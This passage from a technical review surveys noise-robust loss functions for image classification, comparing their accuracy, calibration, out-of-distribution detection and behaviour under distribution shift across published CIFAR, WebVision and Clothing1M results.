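This symmetrised generalized cross-entropy is symmetric for every q. It approaches the linear unhinged loss as q approaches zero, and at q = 1 it equals absolute error up to a constant. The gradient weight is p^q(1 − p) − (p^q − p Σ_k p_k^q)/K. With 100 classes, q = 0.2, p = 0.9 and the remaining probability spread evenly, the weight is 0.32, compared with 0.10 for ordinary generalized cross-entropy. The subtraction thus mainly increases the weight of examples that the network already fits.

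On CIFAR-100, the symmetrised loss raised accuracy from 61.4% to 74.6% with clean labels and from 56.4% to 63.5% with 40% symmetric noise. Symmetry alone does not guarantee tolerance to class-conditional noise, and with 40% noise of this kind the loss reached only 41.1%, below cross-entropy's 45.5%.

In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) attribute the underfitting of generalized cross-entropy to the softmax, which makes the loss non-convex in the network's scores. They derive a replacement by minimising the worst-case expected loss over distributions whose average features are close to those of the training data. It converts scores f_k into probabilities p_k = max(0, 1 + q(f_k + φ))^(1/q), where φ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The training loss for recorded label y is −f_y − φ, which is convex in the scores, though not in the parameters of a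 deep network.

The gradient weight is 1 − s_y, where the s_k are proportional to p_k^(1−q) and sum to 1. With ten classes and q = 0.7, a recorded label with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.92 when another class has a probability of 0.9, nearly as large as under cross-entropy. A recorded label with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.71, seven times that under cross-entropy. Doubtful labels therefore keep most of their weight, but well-fitted examples contribute much more to the gradient than under cross-entropy, which can offset the wrong labels if most labels are correct.

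Finding φ takes a short numerical search for each example, because no general formula exists. Bondugula and colleagues report faster learning than with ordinary generalized cross-entropy, and higher accuracy on WebVision with the same parameter value. When they tuned the parameter for both losses, the difference in accuracy was small. With 40% symmetric noise, the minimax version scored 83.5% on CIFAR-10 and 52.7% on CIFAR-100, against 83.8% and 51.4% for the original. The convex form seems to improve training more than noise tolerance, and it still has a parameter that depends on the noise.

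Hu and Ma build losses from functions of a single variable. Their "target separation" loss is h(p_y) − aΣ_{k≠y} h(p_k), where h is a decreasing function, and it is symmetric if a = 1/(K − 1). Their "binary reduction" compares the recorded label with every other class separately, through r_k = p_y/(p_y + p_k), and averages a two-class loss over these comparisons. They design it to counter the rise they expect in the probabilities of unrelated classes when a network memorises a wrong label.

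Binary reduction also avoids the tiny starting gradients of absolute error. In the simplest case, the two-class loss is 1 − r_k and the gradient weight is the average of r_k(1 − r_k). An untrained network gives the two classes in every pair roughly equal probabilities, so the weight starts at about 0.25 whether there are ten classes or 1,000. Consistent with this, target separation alone did poorly throughout training on CIFAR-100N, while mixtures with binary reduction did much better. When a label is wrong, r_k is close to zero in the comparison with the true class, so the loss barely pushes the wrong label above the true class.

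Hu and Ma's final losses add the two parts and shape the slope with either an exponential or a quadratic function. This flexibility adds several parameters: the shape of each function, the factor a and the weights of the two parts.

### Results on the same benchmarks

The results in the table below come from *Variation-Bounded Loss*, which used an eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 34-layer residual network for CIFAR-100. Accuracies are means over three runs, measured on clean test images after the last epoch. In every noisy column, about 40% of the training labels are wrong. CIFAR-10N refers to the deliberately hard version of the human labels. Variation cross-entropy includes a normalised cross-entropy term.

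| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-10N, human | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, symmetric | CIFAR-100, class-conditional | CIFAR-100N, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.5% | 58.5% | 62.0% | 71.0% | 38.0% | 41.5% | 49.3% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 89.1% | 83.7% | 77.8% | 64.1% | 58.0% | 41.9% | 50.1% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 91.5% | 79.4% | 73.7% | 70.4% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 48.5% |
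| Active-passive (normalised + reverse cross-entropy) | 91.2% | 85.8% | 80.1% | 68.5% | 58.3% | 42.3% | 54.5% |
| Active negative | 91.7% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 70.3% | 61.7% | 45.9% | 56.4% |
| LogitClip | 90.0% | 70.3% | 70.1% | 71.0% | 37.5% | 39.4% | 48.2% |
| Optimized gradient clipping | 88.9% | 83.8% | 76.3% | 68.0% | 57.2% | 37.6% | 53.3% |
| Variation cross-entropy | 91.8% | 87.7% | 81.3% | 72.5% | 64.8% | 51.2% | 57.4% |

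On CIFAR-100, variation cross-entropy gains 27 points over cross-entropy under symmetric noise but only 8 on human labels. Generalized cross-entropy gains 20 points under symmetric noise and less than 1 on human labels. LogitClip and symmetric cross-entropy help on CIFAR-10 but behave much like cross-entropy on CIFAR-100.

The newest losses score similarly on human labels. α-MAE, Lemire Paquin and colleagues' mixture of absolute error and the unhinged loss, reached 81.3% accuracy on the hard version of CIFAR-10N and 59.4% on CIFAR-100N. Hu and Ma's quadratic loss reached 81.8% and 59.8%. The symmetrised generalized cross-entropy scored lower, at 78.5% and 56.3%.

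On Clothing1M, Hu and Ma measured accuracies of 68.0% for cross-entropy, 69.1% for generalized cross-entropy and 70.0% for their exponential loss, the best of the losses they compared. After eight years of new designs, the best result was thus about one point higher than that of generalized cross-entropy, which dates from 2018. The gains were larger on a 50-class subset of WebVision, where the same three losses scored 65.5%, 69.9% and 72.2%.

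Small accuracy differences between losses tested in separate papers mean little. In four papers, an eight-layer network trained with generalized cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise reached 56.3%, 66.1%, 68.2% and 76.3% accuracy. On the WebVision subset, Lemire Paquin and colleagues report 59.4% for generalized cross-entropy, more than ten points below Hu and Ma's figure. Their own symmetrised loss scored 74.0%, but comparing that with Hu and Ma's 72.2% would mix different training procedures.

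Changing the loss also recovers only part of the accuracy that other methods can. *Variation-Bounded Loss* reports that DivideMix, which treats examples with suspect labels as unlabelled, reached 92.6% on the hard version of CIFAR-10N, and 93.7% with variation cross-entropy in place of cross-entropy. These figures are from the best epoch, which favours them somewhat over the last-epoch results in the table, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten points. Robust losses are much simpler to use, and can be combined with such methods.

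### The cost when the labels are clean

On clean CIFAR-10 labels, every loss in the table is within two points of cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, generalized cross-entropy scores seven points lower than cross-entropy, while variation cross-entropy scores 1.5 points higher. Hu and Ma's exponential loss also scored slightly higher than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, with 71.9% against 71.4%. These results suggest that the newest losses do not reduce accuracy when the labels are correct.

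Better tuning of cross-entropy changes that result. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned weight decay for each loss, cross-entropy reached 77.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, compared with 74.6% for their symmetrised loss, 70.7% for the active negative loss and 61.4% for generalized cross-entropy. Symmetric cross-entropy came closest, at 76.4%, but it offered almost no protection against label noise on CIFAR-100, beating cross-entropy by less than a percentage point at 40% symmetric noise.

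These settings were all chosen for 80% noise, so the figures show how much accuracy they lose when the data don't contain that much noise. A milder setting would probably lose less. Even the fractional loss, which adapts during training, scored 70.6% on clean CIFAR-100, against 72.9% for cross-entropy in the same experiments.

### Choosing parameters without clean labels

The best parameters depend on the noise, which is usually unknown. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) note in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that many CIFAR-10 experiments tuned methods on 10,000 clean images, which someone with only noisy data would not have. The usual alternative is to hold out some of the noisy data and choose the setting with the highest accuracy on its recorded labels. Comparing loss values would not work, because changing q or a changes the scale of the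 loss.

Symmetric noise preserves the ranking of the models, as with symmetric losses, but narrows the gaps between them. With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, a 5-point gap in clean accuracy shrinks to 2.8 points on the noisy labels.

Chen and colleagues prove a related result for class-conditional noise. If the correct label is the most common in each class, a perfect classifier also has the highest expected noisy accuracy. They add that with 1,000 held-out examples, there is a 99% probability that the expected noisy accuracy is at most 4.8 points below the measured noisy accuracy. They consider this precise enough for choosing a model, but the margin is larger than the 2.8-point gap above. With 10,000 examples, it falls to 1.5 points. Testing all models on the same held-out examples also makes comparisons more precise than this bound implies.

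Noisy accuracy can still rank imperfect models wrongly. Suppose, as in the earlier table, that annotators label 30% of automobiles as trucks but never mislabel a cat. Calling an automobile a truck lowers the expected noisy accuracy by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per image, while misclassifying a cat lowers it by 1. A model that mistakes automobiles for trucks on 10% of all images therefore gets a higher noisy accuracy than one that misclassifies cats on 5%.

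Human errors can be concentrated in the same way. *crowd-hpo* (2025) cites earlier findings that localised, systematic label noise can make ordinary validation misleading. It also reports that most studies of learning from crowd workers use differing protocols, and that none of those reviewed tuned parameters systematically on noisy crowd labels.

The number of epochs is also a parameter. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) recommends stopping when accuracy on held-out noisy labels starts to fall. Bondugula and colleagues chose both the epoch and the loss parameter by noisy validation accuracy. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, cross-entropy reached 77.3% and generalized cross-entropy 83.8%. The last-epoch results in the table above are 58.5% and 83.7%. The gap between the two losses is therefore 6.5 points in their tests and about 25 in the table. The networks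 differ, but this suggests that much of the benefit of a robust loss is protection against training for too long.

Papers often report accuracy at the epoch that scores best on the clean test set, or the average over the last few epochs. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) also reports test accuracy at the epoch with the highest accuracy on a noisy validation set, which is closer to what a practitioner could obtain.

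Some stopping rules need no held-out labels. Label Wave, for example, tracks the share of training images whose predicted class changes between epochs and stops training at the first minimum of the smoothed curve. But someone must still choose the rule and its settings. Baygorrea and Gomes ranked 16 such rules by their loss on clean labels to select one, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured the winner.

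Another option is to tune the parameters once and reuse them. Lemire Paquin and colleagues chose theirs on 10% of the training data at 80% symmetric noise and kept them for all other noise rates and for human labels. Hu and Ma also used largely the same settings throughout their main experiments. Tuning their exponential loss for 40% class-conditional noise on CIFAR-10 raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 84.0%, a larger gain than most differences between recent losses.

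Training settings other than the loss can matter even more. Lemire Paquin and colleagues normally lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. When they instead kept it constant for 95% of training and then divided it by ten, accuracy with the unhinged loss rose from 42.6% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100 with 40% class-conditional noise. The same change raised accuracy by 8 points for generalized cross-entropy at 40% symmetric noise, but lowered it by 2 points for cross-entropy on clean labels.

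## What robust losses do to predicted probabilities

Benchmarks for noisy labels usually rank losses by accuracy, which depends only on which class gets the highest probability. Many uses of a classifier also depend on the probability itself. For example, a hospital might have radiologists review only the scans that the network classifies with less than 90% confidence.

### Calibration and strictly proper losses

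A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the images it gives a 0.7 probability of being trucks, 70% should be trucks. Formally, P(Y = k | f(X)) = f_k(X) for every class k, where X is the input, Y its true class and f_k(X) the predicted probability of class k. A calibrated classifier can still be no better than guessing, such as one that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 for every image.

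A loss is strictly proper if only the true class probabilities minimize its expected value. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, but absolute error is not. Suppose that among pictures that look exactly like a certain blurred one, 70% show automobiles and 30% show trucks. Let a be the probability that the model assigns to "automobile".

- The expected cross-entropy is −0.7 log a − 0.3 log(1 − a). Its slope is −0.7/a + 0.3/(1 − a), which is zero at a = 0.7.
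- The expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − a) + 0.3a = 0.7 − 0.4a, which keeps falling until a = 1.

Absolute error is therefore lowest for a one-hot prediction that puts all the probability on the more likely class. The expected loss is 0.30 at a = 1 and 0.42 at the correct probability of 0.7. A network that reached this minimum would assign "automobile" a probability of 1 for all these pictures and be wrong on 30% of them. Regression has the same contrast between the mean and the median. If "automobile" counts as 1 and "truck" as 0, the mean of the labels is 0.7 and the median is 1.

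Generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, lies between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. A formula from Bondugula and colleagues implies that its best prediction is proportional to the true probabilities raised to the power 1/(1 − q). With q = 0.7, the power is 3.3, and the prediction for the 70/30 picture is 0.94 and 0.06. Bounded losses sharpen a language model's next-token probabilities in the same way. Raising 0.94 and 0.06 to the power 0.3 and rescaling them to sum to 1 reverses the distortion and gives back 0.7 and 0.3. A one-hot prediction can't be corrected like this, because it is the same for a 51/49 picture as for a 99/1 picture.

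### How noise changes the best prediction

Olmin and Lindsten, in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, worked out what label noise does to these minima. In their noise model, the noise rate η may depend on the input, but the wrong labels fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes. If g_k is the true probability of class k for an input, the probability that its recorded label is k is

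(1 − ηK/(K − 1))·g_k + η/(K − 1).

With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, the factor in front of g_k is 5/9 and the added term is 0.044. The recorded label of the 70/30 picture is then "automobile" with probability 0.43, "truck" with probability 0.21 and each of the other eight classes with probability 0.044. Cross-entropy on the noisy labels is lowest when the network predicts these probabilities. The table gives the best prediction for "automobile" under three losses, for this picture and for one that certainly shows an automobile.

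| Loss | Clear picture, clean labels | Clear picture, 40% noise | 70/30 picture, clean labels | 70/30 picture, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Absolute error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula multiplies every probability by the same positive factor and adds the same constant, so the most probable class does not change. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, any strictly proper loss therefore leads to the same class decisions with and without this noise. Olmin and Lindsten point out that, under these conditions, accuracy is as robust to the noise with cross-entropy as with a symmetric loss.

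Uniform label noise mixes the true probabilities with a uniform distribution, which lowers the highest probability, so a network that minimises cross-entropy on the noisy labels is underconfident on clean data. In a small experiment, Olmin and Lindsten trained networks to separate two rings of points and stopped training early. Flipping 20% of the training labels lowered accuracy on clean data only from 99.2% to 98.4%, but the networks became visibly less certain across the input space.

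They also prove that a robust loss, defined as one whose clean minimisers also minimise the noisy risk, cannot be strictly proper. A strictly proper loss has its only minimum at the class probabilities of the labels it is trained on. Label noise changes those probabilities, so the clean minimiser no longer minimises the noisy risk.

Symmetric losses are not strictly proper, and Olmin and Lindsten show that they also do not guarantee calibrated models. With two classes, such a loss has a minimiser that outputs only two values, one wherever the first class is more likely and the other wherever the second is. These values depend only on the loss, and for absolute error they are 1 and 0. If the pictures become more ambiguous but the more likely class stays the same everywhere, the observed frequencies change while the predictions do not, so the model cannot be calibrated both before and after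 the change.

This matters less when nearly every image has one obvious class, because the one-hot minimiser is then almost calibrated and errs only on the ambiguous images. In the table, for example, absolute error gives the correct probability for the clear picture despite the noise, while cross-entropy gives 0.60. However, the ambiguous images are often the ones for which a user most needs a reliable probability.

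### What remains of the case for robust losses

Olmin and Lindsten conclude that there is no theoretical reason to prefer an arbitrary robust loss to a strictly proper one. Under evenly spread noise, both preserve accuracy and neither guarantees calibration. The lack of a calibration guarantee extends to more complicated noise, since evenly spread noise is a special case of it, but the accuracy result does not. If annotators label 30% of automobiles as trucks and make no other mistakes, a picture with a 60% chance of showing an automobile is labelled an automobile only 42% of the time, and cross-entropy and absolute error both favour "truck".

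The best reply to the argument for cross-entropy is that it assumes the network ends near the minimum of the expected loss, whereas a network trained for long enough on a fixed set of examples memorises them. In experiments on MNIST with 30% and 50% symmetric noise, Olmin and Lindsten found that networks trained with cross-entropy fitted nearly all the recorded labels within 500 epochs, while their accuracy on clean images fell. Networks trained with absolute error from random starting weights remained highly accurate on clean images for 5,000 epochs.

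Absolute error did not prevent memorisation when training started from weights fitted with cross-entropy. Its practical advantage therefore comes from how the weights change during training, which the asymptotic theory does not describe.

Cross-entropy has an advantage when the noise is known, because its predictions can be corrected. For the 70/30 picture, subtracting 0.044 from 0.433 and dividing by 5/9 recovers 0.70. Measurements of calibration on noisy validation data also need correcting. A perfect model gives the 70/30 picture a probability of 0.70, but only 43% of its recorded labels agree, so the model looks badly overconfident. In practice the noise must be estimated. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) estimates the transition table as a by-product of training and uses it to correct the measurement of calibration.

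### Calibration measured under label noise

Bondugula and colleagues measured calibration for cross-entropy, generalized cross-entropy and their minimax version of generalized cross-entropy, using symmetric noise and clean test images. The table gives the static calibration error, averaged over five runs, where lower is better. This measure compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies for every class, not just the top one. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

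| Data set | Cross-entropy, clean | Cross-entropy, 40% noise | Generalized, clean | Generalized, 40% noise | Minimax, clean | Minimax, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.3% | 33.5% | 5.5% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| SVHN | 4.2% | 32.6% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 25.3% | 6.1% | 13.0% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.2% | 6.1% | 22.9% | 37.2% | 22.2% | 23.5% |

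On the three data sets with ten classes, 40% noise severely damaged the calibration of networks trained with cross-entropy, and the robust losses prevented most of the damage, as the theory above predicts. On Fashion-MNIST, the network trained with cross-entropy classified 87.4% of the test images correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most about 13 points of its 33.5% calibration error. Most of the error must therefore come from underconfidence. Generalized cross-entropy reduces this underconfidence by sharpening the probabilities that the noise has flattened, which helps here because most of these images have one clear class. With 20% noise on CIFAR-10, however, cross-entropy and generalized cross-entropy were about equally well calibrated, with errors of 10.2% and 10.9%.

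The ranking reversed on CIFAR-100, where noise reduced the calibration error of cross-entropy from 22.2% to 6.1%, while that of generalized cross-entropy rose to 37.2%. This is probably because networks trained on clean CIFAR-100 labels are overconfident. Noise lowers their confidence and so partly corrects this, whereas sharpening makes it worse. Bondugula and colleagues remark that cross-entropy traded accuracy for better calibration here, with an accuracy of 42.3% against 51.4% for generalized cross-entropy. A robust loss can therefore make a network more accurate while making its probabilities less trustworthy.

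In the same experiments, a convex variant of absolute error had a calibration error of 73.0% on clean CIFAR-10, although it classified 89.3% of the images correctly. Its confidence must have been far too low, whereas the one-hot minimiser would make confidence too high. The variant does not use the softmax function, so this result is weak evidence about training with 1 − p.

### Calibration on shifted data

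Calibration usually gets worse when the test data differ from the training data, even with clean training labels. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after predictions are sorted into bins by confidence. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that a 50-layer network trained with cross-entropy had a calibration error of 4.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 22.6% on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 74.6%, so its confidence dropped much less than its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error rose from 17.1% to 38.3%.

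The broadest recent comparison of training losses under realistic shifts comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 networks on eight tasks, with shifts such as new scanners, new regions and different tissue stains. They compared cross-entropy with three modifications:

- Label smoothing moves a small share λ of each label's probability to a uniform distribution over all the classes.
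- Entropy regularisation adds a penalty for confident predictions.
- Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, which reduces the influence of well-fitted examples.

Label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the best-calibrated raw probabilities on shifted data, but better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary test data. Adjusting the probabilities after training made these changes to the loss unnecessary. Temperature scaling, a common adjustment of this kind, divides all the logits by a constant chosen on validation data. If the validation labels were noisy, it would pull the probabilities towards those of the noisy labels.

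None of these losses is meant to resist wrong labels, and focal loss does roughly the opposite by shifting emphasis towards badly fitted examples. Label smoothing, however, produces targets with the same form as the formula for noisy labels, with λ = ηK/(K − 1). With ten classes, the λ of 0.05 that Roschewitz and colleagues used gives the same expected cross-entropy as symmetric noise at a rate of 4.5%. Some of the underconfidence that noise causes could therefore offset overconfidence on shifted data, and a loss that sharpens probabilities would remove that benefit.

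This is only a prediction. Bondugula and colleagues measured calibration under robust losses, but only on ordinary test images. Roschewitz and colleagues measured it on shifted images, but without robust losses. Few direct measurements combine robust losses with shifted data, so there is little evidence on whether these losses help or harm calibration under shift.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

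There is more evidence on a related task, OOD detection, which means flagging inputs that belong to none of the training classes, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Accuracy is meaningless for these inputs because every class the network can choose is wrong. The simplest detector flags an image if the network's highest class probability is low. Other detectors use the logits or compare the network's internal features with those of the training images.

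Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers. They trained three types of network on 22 sets of labels, of which four were clean, six contained real errors and twelve contained artificial ones. They trained each combination with three random seeds and saved each network both at its best validation accuracy and at the end of training. The unfamiliar images came from seven other collections. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%.

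Training on CIFAR-10 with 9% of the labels wrong lowered the median AUROC by more than 5 points. With the best network for each set of labels, the highest-probability detector scored 91.3% after training on clean CIFAR-10 labels, 85.2% with 9% human errors and 82.5% with 40%. On CIFAR-100, its score fell from 79.9% to 70.9% with 40% human errors. Detectors that measure distances between internal features generally performed better with noisy labels. GRAM, the best detector overall, compares patterns of features from several layers and scored 88.6% after training on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels.

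Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' main finding is that most detectors could barely separate familiar images that the network misclassified from unfamiliar images. For the highest-probability detector, the median AUROC on this comparison was about 50%, which is chance level, however accurate the classifier was. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of at least 60%, and none of the others exceeded 55%.

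This explains why accurate classifiers often seem to be good at detection. The overall AUROC is an average of the scores for correctly classified and misclassified images, weighted by their shares. If a detector scores 93% on the first group and 50% on the second, its overall score is about 91% when the classifier is 95% accurate, but about 80% when the classifier is 70% accurate. The confusion persisted when networks pretrained on ImageNet had to separate known from unknown bird species or aircraft models.

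At the same noise rate, most detectors performed better with human label errors than with symmetric noise, although classification accuracy was similar. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that when errors cluster in certain classes or kinds of image, the network can learn to be less confident on those images, whereas symmetric noise lowers its confidence everywhere. This fits the formula for noisy labels, which flattens all the predictions when η is the same for every input.

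The study varied the labels but trained every network with a standard objective, leaving noise-robust training to future work. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addressed part of that question by testing seven methods for noisy labels, most of which select or relabel suspect examples. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, six of them had accuracies between 74.6% and 79.3%, but their AUROC for detecting images from CIFAR-10 ranged from 47.8% to 77.4%.

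Mao and colleagues also found that label noise can make mistakes and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. For DivideMix, the AUROC for separating the two fell from about 71% after training on clean labels to about 50% after training on noisy ones. Results on real label errors were mixed, and on one collection of food photographs the most accurate method was also the best at detection. Most figures come from single runs. The paper compares generalized cross-entropy with other methods only on accuracy, so it does not show how a robust loss alone affects detection.

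In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) trained networks with two robust losses, generalized and symmetric cross-entropy, then flagged images as unfamiliar if their features were far from their nearest neighbours in the training set. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The cross-entropy column uses a variant of the nearest-neighbour detector, so the differences are not due to the loss alone.

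| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 22.6% | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% symmetric noise | 36.1% | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% symmetric noise | 37.6% | 30.8% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric noise | 66.0% | 39.9% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9% wrong) | 25.1% | 19.4% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10N, hard version (40% wrong) | 30.9% | 35.8% | 34.5% or 25.6% |
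| CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) | 43.2% | 68.5% | 46.1% |

The paper gives two different figures for symmetric cross-entropy on the hard version of CIFAR-10N. Generalized cross-entropy helped at every rate of symmetric noise, but with 40% human errors it did worse than cross-entropy on both data sets. Its classification accuracy on the hard version of CIFAR-10N was still higher, at 83.5% against 80.6% for cross-entropy.

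Al Azad and Ibrahim argue that robust losses correct the output probabilities but don't directly correct the internal features that such detectors rely on. They add a penalty that pushes the features of each batch towards a small number of shared directions. With this penalty, the share of unfamiliar images that were accepted fell to 27.9% on the hard version of CIFAR-10N and 36.5% on CIFAR-100N. Generalized cross-entropy's poor result on CIFAR-100N may also reflect underfitting.

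## How memorised wrong labels harm accuracy on shifted data

A network can memorise a wrong label only by using some feature of the input that sets that example apart, and such a feature may change when the data shift. This is the most direct reason to expect a robust loss to help on shifted data. If a photograph of a truck carries the label "cat", the shape of the truck contradicts the label, so the network has to recognise that particular photograph by incidental details, such as a shadow or the grain of the background. The research on this question distinguishes three kinds of feature:

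- A signal feature determines the true label in the training data and in the shifted data, as the shape of a bird does.
- A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, like the water behind most waterbirds.
- A nuisance feature has nothing to do with the label, but a network with enough of them can tell individual examples apart.

### Weights on nuisance features

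Models with higher ID accuracy usually also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, argue that memorised label noise can reverse this pattern. Their theorem is about a linear classifier, which predicts the positive class if a weighted sum of the features is above zero. It assumes that the signal features separate the two classes perfectly and that the shift changes only the nuisance features, so a classifier that ignored the nuisance features would lose no accuracy under the shift.

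The theorem states three conditions under which the shift probably turns a correct positive prediction into an error:

- The classifier gives a weight of at least a certain size to each nuisance feature that it uses.
- On average, the shift moves these features in the direction that lowers the score.
- The original score is small compared with the total average effect of the shift.

Suppose a classifier gives 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.1 each, no score exceeds 2, and the shift lowers each feature by 0.5 on average. The shift then lowers the score by an average of 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, which turns a score of 2 into −3. If the shift in each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the theorem gives an error probability of at least 98.9%. With 25 such features, the score falls by only 1.25 on average, and most predictions do not change.

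Memorisation matters for the first condition because the signal features cannot fit a wrong label, so the classifier has to put weight on nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for the linear model with the smallest weights that fits every noisy label. If the noise is hard enough to fit, at least one nuisance weight must be large. This falls short of the theorem's condition, which covers every nuisance feature in use, but a simulation supports the link between memorisation and lower OOD accuracy. With one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the labels flipped, adding training data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. With clean labels, it raised both.

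The second condition is the hardest to meet. In the simulation, Sanyal and colleagues built the shift from the trained classifier, moving each nuisance feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. Natural shifts are not built around a particular classifier. They also varied the direction of the shift, and found that ID and OOD accuracy were negatively related when the shift lay within 45° of the most harmful direction. The relationship became positive as the angle approached 90°. They argue that a slight alignment with the harmful direction is enough for the theorem. However, a random direction in 299 dimensions is nearly always within about 10° of a right angle to the weights, so a random shift would do little harm in this simulation. Spurious features make a harmful alignment more likely, because the network gives them a lot of weight and the shift breaks their link with the label.

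### Coloured digits and satellite images

Both image experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line* include a spurious feature. The first uses coloured MNIST, with labels for whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Sanyal and colleagues flipped labels at random, then linked the colour of some digits to the resulting labels. The link covered 35% of the digits in one training domain, 70% in another and 10% in the shifted test set. They trained networks of different widths until each fitted every training label. With little noise, the networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, but with more noise the relationship reversed.

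The second experiment used satellite images with five labels, such as "military facility". Each label was paired with a region of the world, and 90% of the training images followed this pairing. Sanyal and colleagues added label noise with a probability of 50%. The shifted test images came from a later period. The researchers fine-tuned about 400 networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, with different architectures, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

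Among the networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The relationship was positive among networks that fitted all the clean labels. It was weaker but still positive among networks that early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller width had kept from completely fitting the noisy labels. When the researchers removed the spurious link between region and label but kept the noise, ID and OOD accuracy were almost unrelated. The reversal therefore required both the memorised noise and the spurious feature.

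These correlations describe how models rank, so they matter most for model selection. Picking the fully fitted network with the best ID accuracy would tend to give one of the worst on shifted images. The correlations do not measure how much OOD accuracy a given network loses by memorising wrong labels, and they cannot separate the effect of early stopping from that of regularisation or width. The 50% noise rate is also higher than in the human-labelled data sets described earlier.

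### Why noise favours the spurious feature

In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) explain the connection between noise and spurious features by counting the labels a classifier must memorise. They consider a binary linear classifier with more nuisance features than training examples. Gradient descent on cross-entropy then tends towards the smallest weights that fit all the labels.

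They compare two such solutions. One uses the signal features, the other uses the spurious features, and both use nuisance features to memorise whatever remains. Let γ be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the true label. With n = 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, the expected numbers of memorised labels are:

| Noise rate η | Classifier using the signal | Classifier using the spurious feature | Difference |
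|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 40% | 400 | 402 | 2 |

At 25% noise, the classifier using the signal has to memorise the 250 wrong labels. The classifier using the spurious feature has to memorise 255 labels, made up of the 247.5 flipped labels among the 990 typical examples and 7.5 of the 10 exceptions. Noise has flipped the labels of the other 2.5 exceptions to the class that the spurious feature predicts. Noise makes both classifiers memorise more, but it shrinks the signal's advantage.

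Each memorised label adds roughly the same amount, C, to the squared size of the weights. The classifier using the spurious feature therefore has smaller weights overall if

‖w_signal‖² − ‖w_spurious‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C,

where the left-hand side counts only the weights on the signal and spurious features themselves. The right-hand side is 10C with clean labels and 5C with 25% noise. Suppose the signal needs 7C more than the spurious feature, because the shape of a bird is more complex than a blue background. Gradient descent then favours the signal when the labels are clean and the background when 25% of them are wrong.

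The condition compares only two pure solutions, but a trained classifier usually mixes the features. Still, Qiao and Low found the predicted pattern in a simulation with 3,000 nuisance features. A classifier trained on clean labels was almost perfect on test examples in which the spurious feature was misleading. As the noise rate rose, errors on these examples increased much faster than errors on typical ones. The problem comes from limited data, because cross-entropy tolerates such noise when data are unlimited.

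More data helps in this theory. Doubling n doubles the right-hand side, which favours the signal, and larger training sets reduced all test errors in the simulation. Sanyal and colleagues found that more data lowered OOD accuracy, probably because they studied a different kind of shift. Their shift changes the nuisance features, so every extra memorised label can make the classifier more vulnerable. In Qiao and Low's test, only the group proportions change, so memorisation harms accuracy mainly by favouring the spurious feature.

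### Noise-robust algorithms on coloured digits

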